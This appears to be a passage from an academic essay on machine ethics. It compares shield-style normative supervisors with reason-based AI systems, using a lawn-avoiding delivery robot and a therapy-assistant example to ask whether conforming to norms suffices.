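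Neufeld and colleagues describe their supervisor as a way to make "artificial amoral agents" act as a moral agent might in certain contexts. They do not claim that the combination of supervisor and agent is an artificial moral agent. In her dissertation, Neufeld also says that she does not claim to design ethical agents. Jahn and colleagues treat their system as if it were a moral agent without claiming that it is one.

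*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes a behavioural test for the difference. The experimenter raises the cost of a morally relevant act, such as helping another agent, and checks whether the agent still performs it. The experimenter must also raise the cost of a morally neutral act, because an agent that ignores all costs is merely inflexible. The paper reports only the helping test for its own agents, so it draws no conclusion about their moral cognition.

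A shielded robot would pass this test. It keeps off the lawn however long the detour becomes, but takes the shorter route if the owner paves the lawn and the label changes. A robot trained with a penalty would fail once the detour reduced its reward by more than the penalty would and it had time to retrain. But the shielded robot's policy may still rank crossing the lawn first and depend on the shield to block that choice at every delivery. The test therefore does not distinguish a system that acts for the right reason from one in which a filter overrules an indifferent policy.

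There is a good case that conforming to a side constraint is enough to respect it. Nozick's side constraints apply to actions, and a driver who stops at a red light only for fear of a fine still complies. Motives are also hard to verify. Huemer doubts that people can be completely certain of even their own intentions, while anyone with the right labels can check whether a robot was on the lawn. Requiring only conformity also makes the designers' task easier, because they can enforce a norm without claiming to have built something that understands it.

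The case for deliberation is that rules have exceptions and can conflict. Jahn and colleagues argue that a fixed set of rules would have to capture the full moral complexity of its setting in advance, which is hardly possible for general-purpose systems. In the therapy assistant example, a rule that usually protects patients endangers one who announces that he will hurt himself, because an agent that merely conforms to the rule will stay silent.

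But when such a case first arises, the reason-based systems apply ranked rules to labels, much as the normative supervisor does, and do not deliberate. A judge or adviser deliberates afterwards and says which reason should have prevailed. The owner of a norm base could make the same correction by adding an exception. If a system learns from cases, its designers do not have to foresee every conflict, but each correction may have to wait for a failure, as when the therapy assistant learns to report a risk of self-harm only after it has failed to report one.
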